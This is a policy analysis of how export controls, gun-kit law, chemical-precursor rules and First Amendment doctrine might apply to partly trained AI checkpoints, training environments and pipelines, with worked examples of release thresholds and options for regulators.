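On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The proposal, Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), names the broad areas, such as large models, agents and computing clusters. The technical limits are in an annex.

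*Nanfengchuang*'s *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes the limits for large models. The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its computation reaches 10^26 floating-point operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world

The core technology reportedly includes weights, key checkpoints, source code and training know-how, but the main text of the announcement doesn't list them. If the final annex lists them, China will regulate checkpoints and training methods as items in their own right, which neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act does.

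Reward environments are a less certain case. Their code and scoring methods might count as source code or training know-how. Some could also be covered because of what they train models to do. The 23 technologies listed in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* include AI-driven generation of malicious code, whose export the draft would ban, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, whose export it would restrict. An environment that trains models to find vulnerabilities could plausibly fall under the restriction, whatever the size of the model.

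The draft would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data," whatever the model's size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). A developer that used such data in pretraining couldn't avoid these rules by skipping the last stages of training.

The entries for agents differ because they are based on performance. One covers planning technology that can split a job into 20 or more steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and complete at least 90 percent of the steps. A developer could stay below those figures by publishing an agent before training it with reinforcement learning.

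### Applying the tests to an unfinished model

Suppose a Chinese company has a checkpoint with 2 trillion weights, of which the model uses 50 billion for each token. The company has pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens but has not done any post-training. By the usual estimate, the computation so far is

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24

Suppose also that the checkpoint ranks 60th in the world, and that post-training would take another 10^24 operations and lift it to 5th.

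| Test | Limit | Unfinished checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^26 operations | 6 × 10^24, below | 7 × 10^24, below |
| Size | 2 trillion weights | 2 trillion, restricted | 2 trillion, restricted |
| Ranking | Top ten | 60th, below | 5th, restricted |

The ranking test covers the finished model but not the checkpoint, and the computation test covers neither. The size test covers both, because training changes the values of the weights but not their number. The developer chooses that number before training begins, so stopping early doesn't lower it. Kimi K3, which People's Daily Online (2026) described in July as the world's largest open model, has 2.8 trillion weights, so every checkpoint from its training, including the first, would have met the size test.

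That first checkpoint would also have been useless, but a size test treats it the same as the finished model. A regulator could avoid some of these pointless cases by adding a minimum amount of computation, but the minimum would have to be well below what a finished model needs.

The size test also misses strong smaller models. *Nanfengchuang* points out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten even though its 1.6 trillion weights put it below the limit. A developer could evade the rule by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights and publishing it before post-training. Models of a fixed size also keep getting better as training methods improve, as Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics, so the limit will become less useful.

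Each of the draft's three alternative tests covers some models that the others miss. But a checkpoint with fewer than 2 trillion weights, modest computation and a poor ranking would meet none of them, even if outsiders could cheaply train it into the top ten.

### What happens to an open release

Meeting one of the tests would have little effect on a company that wants to publish its weights. In a question-and-answer statement (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licenses and similar measures, so companies could export almost as soon as they filed. The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

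The hypothetical 2-trillion-weight checkpoint would therefore be restricted technology until the company published it. The company would automatically get a license to publish it, and after publication the controls would no longer apply. The same would presumably be true of the code and environments. *Nanfengchuang* expects no real restriction on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed 2 trillion weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but its weights aren't public, so the public-domain exclusion doesn't apply to it.

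The controls matter more for private deals. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting a foreign owner take control of it. The duty also covers exports that were already under way on that date. *Nanfengchuang* connects the policy to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

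ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that selling access to a hosted model through websites, apps or programming interfaces doesn't count as exporting the technology under China's controls, even when the model itself is restricted. By contrast, the June 2026 US directive on two Claude models required a license for foreign users, even though the models never left Anthropic's servers.

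Companies have treated registration as necessary for open releases too. On 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them overseas. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for several models, including some not yet released, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

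The ministry mainly asks registrants to identify the parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its expected value, a list that includes no test score. Registration gives the government a record and some warning, but it doesn't establish what outsiders could turn an unfinished model into. It could still help with releases that arrive in parts. If a company published weights in March and listed training technology in September, it would have to register both, and an official could notice at the second filing that the two belonged together.

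Public comments closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December, and the registration duty lasts until one takes effect. Beijing could reverse its choice to make licensing automatic. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights and had not settled how to balance openness against control. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). With registration in place, Beijing would need fewer new steps to change its policy.

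### The American control on weights

The United States tried a narrower control in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting such weights would have required a license, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. The category covered only weights, not training code or environments. An unfinished checkpoint would have been covered only if its training had already passed 10^26 operations.

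BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risk at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would smuggle a model worse than one they could download.

Another exemption bears directly on partly trained weights. BIS left out models that someone had made by training a published model further, as long as the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose a developer had published a checkpoint trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and a company had then finished it privately with another 9 × 10^24. The total would be

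9.5 × 10^25 + 0.9 × 10^25 = 1.04 × 10^26

The finished weights would have been closed and above the limit, but the company could still have exported them without a license because the extra training was below 10^25. The exemption kept ordinary fine-tuning free of paperwork, but it would also have covered most of the work of finishing a checkpoint.

BIS never enforced the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the whole framework and told its officials not to apply it.

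### How American law defines technology and publication

Even without ECCN 4E091, a rule could cover training materials under the general definitions in US export law. The Export Administration Regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development, production or use of an item. Under a note in the regulations, modifying an item creates a new item, and information on how to make the modification is development or production technology for the new item. On that reading, a training pipeline is technology for making the finished model even when the starting weights came from someone else. A scorer is a program, so the regulations would treat it as software.

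Many controls cover only technology that is "required" for a controlled product, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the regulations' example, a product needs a license if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Technologies A, B and C together can make a version that runs at up to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E raises that to 400 or more. Only D and E are "required," so only they need a license.

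This is close to the question of what published environments add to a release. In the earlier invented example, the medium actor could train the checkpoint past the threshold only with the developer's artifacts. For that actor, the public tools are like A, B and C, and the artifacts are like D and E. But the large actor could pass the threshold without the artifacts, so for that actor they would not be "required". This problem doesn't arise in the regulations' megahertz example because each technology there has a fixed limit. A rule for training artifacts would also need to specify a budget.

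Two obstacles keep these definitions from applying now. First, technology can only be "required" for a controlled product, and no general category for capable models has replaced ECCN 4E091. Second, the regulations generally stop covering unclassified technology and software once someone publishes them, which means making them available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting them on a website that anyone can visit is enough. Putting environments in a public library would also count as publication, but selling them to selected customers under confidentiality agreements would not.

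One exception to the publication rule covers certain computer files for making a firearm or its frame. Since 2020, the regulations have continued to apply to these files after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or an automated machine tool. The government reasoned that such a file does more than explain how a gun works, because a machine can follow it with little human skill. A tested training pipeline is partly similar, because it contains instructions that rented computers carry out.

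The comparison with gun files is weaker for a pipeline that nobody designed for a dangerous purpose. A gun file makes one kind of object, while a pipeline can train a model in mathematics or hacking, depending on the tasks it is given. An exception modeled on the gun rule would fit a cyberattack environment with a ready-made script better than a general library such as prime-rl.

Another exception resembles China's registration system. People who publish source code for some nonstandard kinds of encryption must notify the government by email. They don't need approval, but officials know where to find the code.

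In September 2026 Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints." For partly trained weights, the clearest chokepoint is before the first upload. Another could be a private sale of environments, since the seller can choose its customers. Controlling the computers outsiders use to finish the training would be harder, because the runs vary widely in size. A cloud provider would notice a run as large as INTELLECT-3's, but one like Ivison and colleagues' would look like ordinary customer use.

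### Gun kits and "readily converted"

The problem of products sold almost complete has already come up in American gun law. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires commercial gun sellers to have a license, mark each gun with a serial number, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. Some companies sold kits of unfinished parts and claimed that the law didn't apply until the buyer had built the gun.

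The act defines a firearm to include a weapon that will fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. It separately covers the frame or receiver, the main part that holds a gun's working mechanism. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule applying these definitions to some parts kits and unfinished frames. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the rule, rejecting a claim that it was invalid on its face.

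Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that words for manufactured things can include unfinished ones when their purpose is clear, as when people call a boxed set of parts a table. He relied on one kit that a person who had never seen it before made into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The act itself lists starter guns as weapons, although they need some work before they can fire a bullet. The Court accepted that some kits might not count because they are too incomplete or too hard to finish.

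ATF's rule defined "readily" as a process that is fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, though not necessarily the quickest or easiest one. It listed eight factors. The costs and methods described in earlier sections suggest how each might apply to partly trained weights:

| ATF's factor | What an assessor of weights might ask |
|---|---|
| Time | Does finishing take days, like Ivison's runs, or months, like INTELLECT-3? |
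| Ease | Can someone run a script, or must they find working settings? |
| Expertise | Could an AI agent do the engineering? |
| Equipment | Does it take one rented GPU or hundreds? |
| Availability of parts | Are the environments and demonstrations public? |
| Expense | Is the cost nearer $70 or $1.5 million? |
| Scope | How much must training change the model? |
| Feasibility | Do training runs often fail or ruin the model? |

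ATF also allowed officials to consider templates, tools, instructions and marketing that a seller supplied with an unfinished frame. A blank piece of metal that was not a firearm frame when sold alone could therefore count as one when sold with a matching template. This part of the rule is the most useful for AI, because an assessor following it would judge the weights together with the published pipeline and consider whether the developer advertised how easily users could complete the training.

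Two justices dissented. One of them, Clarence Thomas, objected that Congress had included the phrase about conversion in the part of the definition that covers weapons but not in the part on frames and receivers. He thought ATF had in effect added it. A regulator applying an AI law to unfinished models would face the same objection if the law referred only to a "model" above some score. A legislature that wants to cover reachable capability would do better to write that into the definition.

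The comparison with guns fails in several ways. A pistol kit has one obvious use, while a base model could become a tutor, a programming assistant or a hacking tool. Investigators can also see whether a finished gun fires, whereas a capability threshold is a point on a scale, and two testers may disagree about whether the same model has crossed it.

The gun rule's remedies also depend on kits being sold individually. A seller can put a serial number on each frame and check each buyer. A person who finishes one kit has one gun, but a team that finishes a published checkpoint can give copies to anyone. The cost of finishing a checkpoint is also likely to fall, while a kit that takes 21 minutes to build this year will take about as long next year.

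Either kind of rule would have to deal with innocent releases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately about sellers who don't realize that their kits count as firearms, and noted that some of the act's crimes require a willful violation. An AI rule that required intent would give a similar defense to a researcher who published a checkpoint without knowing what later training could do.

### Chemical precursors

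Chemical controls cover ingredients rather than unfinished products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines a precursor as any chemical that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by any method. An outright ban on precursors would therefore cover a large part of the chemical industry. The convention instead treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

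The convention also sorts the chemicals that need monitoring into three schedules. One reason for putting a precursor in the strictest schedule is that it can be used in the final step of making a chemical weapon and has little or no peaceful use. Precursors that industry uses in large amounts face lighter controls. Under the least strict schedule, a factory generally has to be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical a year.

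American drug law takes a similar approach. Companies that handle listed chemicals must identify their customers, keep records and report unusually large orders. It is a crime to distribute a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. A seller can be guilty without taking part in making the drug, but ordinary sales remain legal.

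Both systems exist because the dangerous product is easier to prevent than to find. Ingredients pass through a limited number of factories and dealers before they reach a hidden laboratory. The convention's two criteria, how close an ingredient is to the finished weapon and how much peaceful use it has, also make sense for training artifacts. A biology dataset that a developer had deliberately removed from pretraining would rank high on closeness. General training code would be a very low priority for control because thousands of harmless projects use it.

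The comparison fails on quantity. A factory uses up its ingredients and has to order more, so the size of its orders gives some evidence of its plans. One download of a dataset can supply any number of training runs, and a harmless researcher downloads exactly the same file as an attacker.

Chemists can also identify a listed substance in a laboratory and say which reaction comes last, but training has no fixed last step. An environment's subject doesn't reliably predict which skills it will improve. Training on office tasks, for example, improved coding. A list of dangerous environments could therefore miss some important ones and burden the makers of others.

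The customer checks transfer better, but only to materials that a company sells or hosts, because nobody can screen the people who use a public download page. Mercor knows who buys its training tasks, and Thinking Machines can watch how customers use Tinker. Either could refuse a buyer or report a suspicious request, as a chemical dealer does.

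## Should training artifacts be regulated, or should the release test change?

To prevent evasion of a capability threshold, a government could restrict the materials used to finish a model's training, or it could change the test it applies to releases. Changing the test works better in most cases. A general list of controlled artifacts would mostly burden researchers, although there is a good case for a narrow control on specialist biology data.

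A government has at least five options:

- list environments, training code, demonstrations and intermediate checkpoints as controlled items
- test the whole release for reachable capability
- count training computation or size instead of testing capability
- hold developers responsible for modifications they could have foreseen
- restrict only environments for named dangerous fields

### Three releases to try the rules on

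The numbers here are invented. As in the earlier example, the threshold is 60 on a test of some dangerous skill, and the rule is meant to protect against an actor with $500,000.

A university publishes a 32-billion-parameter model with all its data, code, environments and checkpoints, much as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. Training took about 10^24 operations. The model scores 15, and the actor could raise its score to 25 using everything in the release.

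A company publishes a near-frontier base model with its own environments. The model scores 35 as released. The actor could raise it to 48 with the weights alone and to 70 with the environments. It has 1.5 trillion weights, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the computation is

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

In the split case, the company publishes only those weights, in March. An unrelated start-up publishes equally good environments in September. The actor can reach 48 until September and 70 afterwards.

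A good rule would leave the university alone and stop the company from publishing its weights and environments together. It would also address the split case.

| Rule | University | Company | Split case |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of artifacts | Restricts harmless materials | Stops the environments | Stops the environments in September |
| Whole-release test | Allows the release, after an expensive test | Stops the combination but allows the weights alone | Allows both parts |
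| Computation or size | Allows the release | Depends on the limit | Treats the weights the same way and ignores the environments |
| Developer responsibility | Allows the release, with some legal risk | Penalizes the company if harm follows | Leaves the two publishers to blame each other |
| Named fields | Usually allows the release | Stops the environments only if they cover a named field | Stops the environments only if they cover a named field |

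### A list of controlled artifacts

The split case is the best argument for a list of regulated training artifacts. By September nobody can recall the weights, so only the environments can still be withheld. A list would give officials power over the start-up even though the start-up never publishes a model. It could also cover private sales. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House panel on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

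One objection to regulating training artifacts is that most are general-purpose, and good training code is already freely available. Supporters could exempt general code and still regulate environments and demonstrations. But training in ordinary coding environments also seems to improve a model's hacking ability, so the rules would have to cover thousands of harmless tasks or leave out some that matter.

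Safety research also depends on training artifacts. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight risk needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Mao and colleagues needed OLMo 2's public checkpoints to show that two checkpoints with the same score can respond very differently to further training. Regulators need this kind of study, and a list of regulated artifacts that included checkpoints could have prevented it.

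Supporters of regulation could propose giving approved researchers access, which would preserve some of this work but exclude people without the right institution or nationality. The objection is much weaker if the rules cover only a narrow list of artifacts. For example, other researchers could still study O'Brien's filtered biology models without the documents that the team withheld.

Defining which environments the list should cover is a harder problem. A list of all environments with more than 10,000 tasks would include Olmo 3's set of about 105,000 prompts but exempt the 1,700 coding tasks that greatly improved Kimi K2.7 Code. A broad definition would also restrict the tests that evaluators use to look for dangerous skills, since a benchmark with an automatic scorer can serve as an environment. Officials could instead control any environment that raised a reference model's score by more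 than, say, ten points. That would be more accurate, but it would require testing each environment instead of checking it against a list.

An American list would not stop anyone from publishing abroad. Lambert argues that a bad actor can easily get a model's weights if China doesn't ban the model too. Environments are usually much smaller files than weights and even easier to copy. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models also do little about misuse at home.

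A list could still keep materials out of circulation if they existed only inside one American company. But leading companies already keep their best environments private, so for now the list would mostly affect universities and open developers.

### Testing everything in the release

Under a whole-release test, the evaluator trains the model with everything the developer plans to publish and compares the resulting score with the threshold. The university's release passes with a score of 25. The company's full release fails with 70, but the company could publish the weights alone, which score 48.

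Testing a model with the training materials its developer releases gives developers a reason to publish less, because each extra dataset can raise but not lower the tested score. A regulator could reduce that incentive by having evaluators use the best public training materials in every test. Publishing a dataset no better than those already available would then not affect the result.

The test doesn't solve the split case, because the weights reach only 48 in March and the regulator allows them. A safety margin of 12 points would lower the limit from 60 to 48 and block them, but it would also block every other model that reached 48, including many that nobody would ever train past 60.

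The government could require the start-up to test its environments before publishing them. If the start-up had to train the five strongest open models at $500,000 each, the test would cost $2.5 million, more than many start-ups or university groups could pay. A public evaluator could run the tests instead, perhaps only for large collections or those in dangerous fields.

Even the university's own test is hard to justify, because spending $500,000 to confirm that a weak model stays weak would waste money that could go to research. This rule therefore needs a cheap way to decide who has to test.

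### Counting computation or size

A computation limit is easy to apply and hard to evade by stopping early. If the company left out a last stage that used 5 percent of its computation, its total would still be about 1.7 × 10^25. Nothing published in September would change how the limit applies to the March weights, so nobody has to predict future environments.

The outcome depends on where the government sets the limit. The EU's limit of 10^25 training operations would cover the company's model, while California's 10^26 and the 2-trillion-weight limit in China's draft would not. None of the three would cover the university.

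Computation is a poor indicator of what a model learned, so a company that had carefully removed biology from its pretraining data would face the same restriction as one that hadn't. Distillation and better training methods would also weaken a limit based on computation, as described earlier.

Computation is therefore a better basis for deciding who must test than for deciding who may publish. With a limit of 10^25, the company would have to run the full test and the university would not. A second trigger could cover any model that scored above some lower level as released, which would include some strong small models.

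### Responsibility for foreseeable modifications

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in August 2026, calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The law could extend this duty to foreseeable risks from what other people do with the weights.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill called SB 1047. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* explains that the bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against dangerous use. An open-weight developer probably couldn't have met the second requirement, so in practice it would have had to certify the model or keep the weights private.

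The company in the example would have trouble claiming it didn't expect users to continue the training, because people download base models to train them further and this company supplied the environments. The removal of safeguards is just as predictable. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A lawsuit could also uncover internal tests and messages that would help distinguish deliberate evasion from an honest release.

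In the split case, each publisher could blame the other. The company could have foreseen that someone would publish environments, but not these particular ones. The start-up could have foreseen that people would use its environments on the strongest open weights, so it might have the weaker defense. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable.

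Liability also applies only after the harm is done. If an attack caused $10 billion in damage and the developer had $500 million, victims could recover at most 5 percent of their losses from the developer. The university should win any case against it, but the legal costs might discourage publication. Liability is therefore a useful supplement to testing, especially against dishonest developers, but a poor substitute for it.

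### Environments for named dangerous fields

A rule could restrict only training environments for fields such as biological weapons and cyberattack. It would not cover most university releases. It also would not cover the company's environments if they taught general coding and long tasks, even though such training can apparently raise a model's hacking score, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In cybersecurity, the rule would also restrict a lot of legitimate work. Students and professionals learn from practice exercises, and OpenAI used such exercises in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. Defenders and evaluators would lose material made for them, while attackers could get much of the same benefit from ordinary coding tasks.

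Biology is a better fit for the rule because specialist material is scarcer there and general training is less likely to replace it. The rule should therefore cover datasets as well as environments. It could start by barring developers from publishing the hazardous documents they remove from pretraining data. That alone would give developers a reason not to filter, so the rule would also have to cover similar collections from developers that never filtered.

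### Using the rules together

A workable system could use computation or the released score to decide which developers must test, and the whole-release test to decide what they may publish. It would also place a narrow control on hazardous biology data and hold developers liable for hiding results. This system would leave the university alone and stop the company from publishing its environments with the weights.

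The split case would remain only partly solved. A public evaluator could retest strong open models as new materials appeared and warn likely targets, but it couldn't stop the start-up. Stopping it would require restricting the publication of ordinary text and source code, which American courts treat differently from weights.

### Source code in American courts

The First Amendment bars laws that abridge freedom of speech. The main precedents on software come from encryption disputes in the 1990s, which *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes in detail. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused.

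Bernstein sued and won in district court, which held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the Snuffle code was protected, because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. The panel did not extend this protection to object code, the form that machines run.

That opinion no longer has legal force. According to *Expressive Software Development* (Silva, 2026), the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended as moot.

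In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but still upheld an order against posting it.

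Even if code counts as speech, the government can sometimes restrict it. When a rule limits expression only as a side effect, courts apply "intermediate scrutiny," which requires the rule to substantially serve an important public interest. Silva quotes the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, who found that courts had applied this test in every such code case except Bernstein's and that the government had never failed it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software is speech.

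### Are environments and code more clearly speech than weights?

Rozenshtein argues that weights generally aren't speech because they are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine, and even a skilled engineer can't read them. He allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a protest or when a restriction stops people from using a model at all. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion and compare weights to object code.

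Barthold (2026) argues more broadly in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive what AI models write, and that the First Amendment protects developers' choices of training data and alignment objectives as a form of editorial control. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

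On almost any of these views, training code and environments have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than weights do. Engineers write training loops in languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. An environment usually contains tasks in plain language and a scorer in source code, and demonstrations are ordinary text. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, particularly in academic work, and Rozenshtein contrasts weights with the readable code that people use to develop them.

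The free-speech claim is weaker for some artifacts. Intermediate checkpoints are weights, and publishing more of them doesn't make them more readable. A finished pipeline is partly a set of instructions for rented computers, and under *Corley* a program that communicates only with a machine isn't protected. Other AI models wrote many of Olmo 3's demonstrations, so protection for those demonstrations might depend on readers' right to receive them or on Ai2's choices in selecting them.

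Silva observes that programmers now build most software from other people's code and suggests that courts might treat the selection of that code as editorial expression. His argument could help people who make such selections, including Ai2, which assembled Olmo 3's coding environments from other groups' datasets. The theory is new, and Silva warns that it could make many software regulations very hard to defend.

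A list of controlled artifacts would therefore restrict the materials with the strongest claim to protection and leave the finished weights unrestricted. Restricting only artifacts in named fields would narrow the rule but could create another legal problem, because courts apply "strict scrutiny" to rules that depend on the subject of a text. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction. A computation limit doesn't depend on subject and should be easier to defend.

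A biology rule might survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered only help to particular groups, while a publication rule would keep a dataset from everyone.

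An outright order not to publish research would face an even higher standard. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the order failed in practice.

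Licensing has better prospects. If courts treat a release license as a restraint on speech, Mark and Scher expect it to need four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A whole-release test could provide clear standards if its threshold and the attacker's budget were published. Conner notes that officials had not released the current federal framework publicly, so it could not meet that requirement if it became mandatory.

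Prompt decisions are harder because training takes time. Prime Intellect needed two months for INTELLECT-3, so a regulator would probably have to ask developers to finish the training before applying. A rule like SB 1047's, which made developers certify that a model was safe enough, might also have to shift the burden of proof, so that the government had to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher think courts might not require these safeguards if they considered the license content-neutral.

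### What companies, researchers and legislators want

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about whether to ban open models, especially Chinese ones, and training artifacts have received little attention. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

In July, Anthropic published a statement opposing a ban on open-weight models. The company called for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It said testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. The statement doesn't mention environments, checkpoints or pipelines.

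The statement favorably describes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. This would spare the university in the example, but it could also exempt the company's base model, which scores only 35 as released. To prevent that, the law would have to define "sufficiently capable" by how capable outsiders could make the model.

Anthropic also wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which companies collect a model's answers to train their own models. Those answers can end up in published demonstrations, but Anthropic's statement covers only how companies collect them.

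In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) criticizes Anthropic's position and notes that the company has never released an open-weight model. Anthropic denies that it is trying to protect its business.

NVIDIA organized the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, in defense of open weights. The signatories include Microsoft, as well as OpenAI and Google, which signed a few days after that date. The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition and argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic disputes this for biology, where an attack could spread quickly while vaccines and other defenses take years.

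The letter addresses training artifacts more directly than Anthropic does. The signatories ask policymakers to invest in "shared training assets," including datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, so they want the government to fund much of what a list would restrict. Some of them have a commercial interest in this. Prime Intellect, for example, runs a library of environments, and Applied Compute trains models for customers. The letter proposes no special treatment for datasets in dangerous fields.

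The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from October, proposes giving AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

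The proposal covers weights but not training artifacts, and it could give companies a new reason to publish unfinished models. A company whose finished model failed the evaluation shortly before a deadline could submit an earlier checkpoint that passed. The requirement that models be "capable" would discourage very weak submissions, but the evaluators would still need to train the checkpoint further to know what they were approving.

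Congress has focused on where models come from. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The joint House report of 20 November warns that people can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars of computing, a concern about reachable capability rather than origin.

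*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work. The report's finding about American firms that supply training data is related to training artifacts, but it concerns Chinese developers' access to that data rather than what anyone may publish. Rules based on a model's origin would also fail to cover an American company that released a weak checkpoint with strong training environments.

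Lambert opposes bans and believes that only a global agreement could limit the capability of open models. He also argues that dangerous capabilities spread faster through hacked or misused hosted models than through fine-tuning an open model with more than a trillion weights, because the fine-tuning is complex. His argument is weaker for releases that include a training pipeline, which would remove some of that complexity. Lambert helped build the Olmo models, and a broad list of regulated artifacts would restrict releases like those.

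Among the researchers, Casper and colleagues come closest to taking a position on artifacts, and they favor openness about methods. A writer in Lawfare calls for "component-by-component scrutiny" of the risks of open models instead of all-or-nothing rules. That approach would at least let regulators treat a hazardous biology dataset differently from a general training loop.
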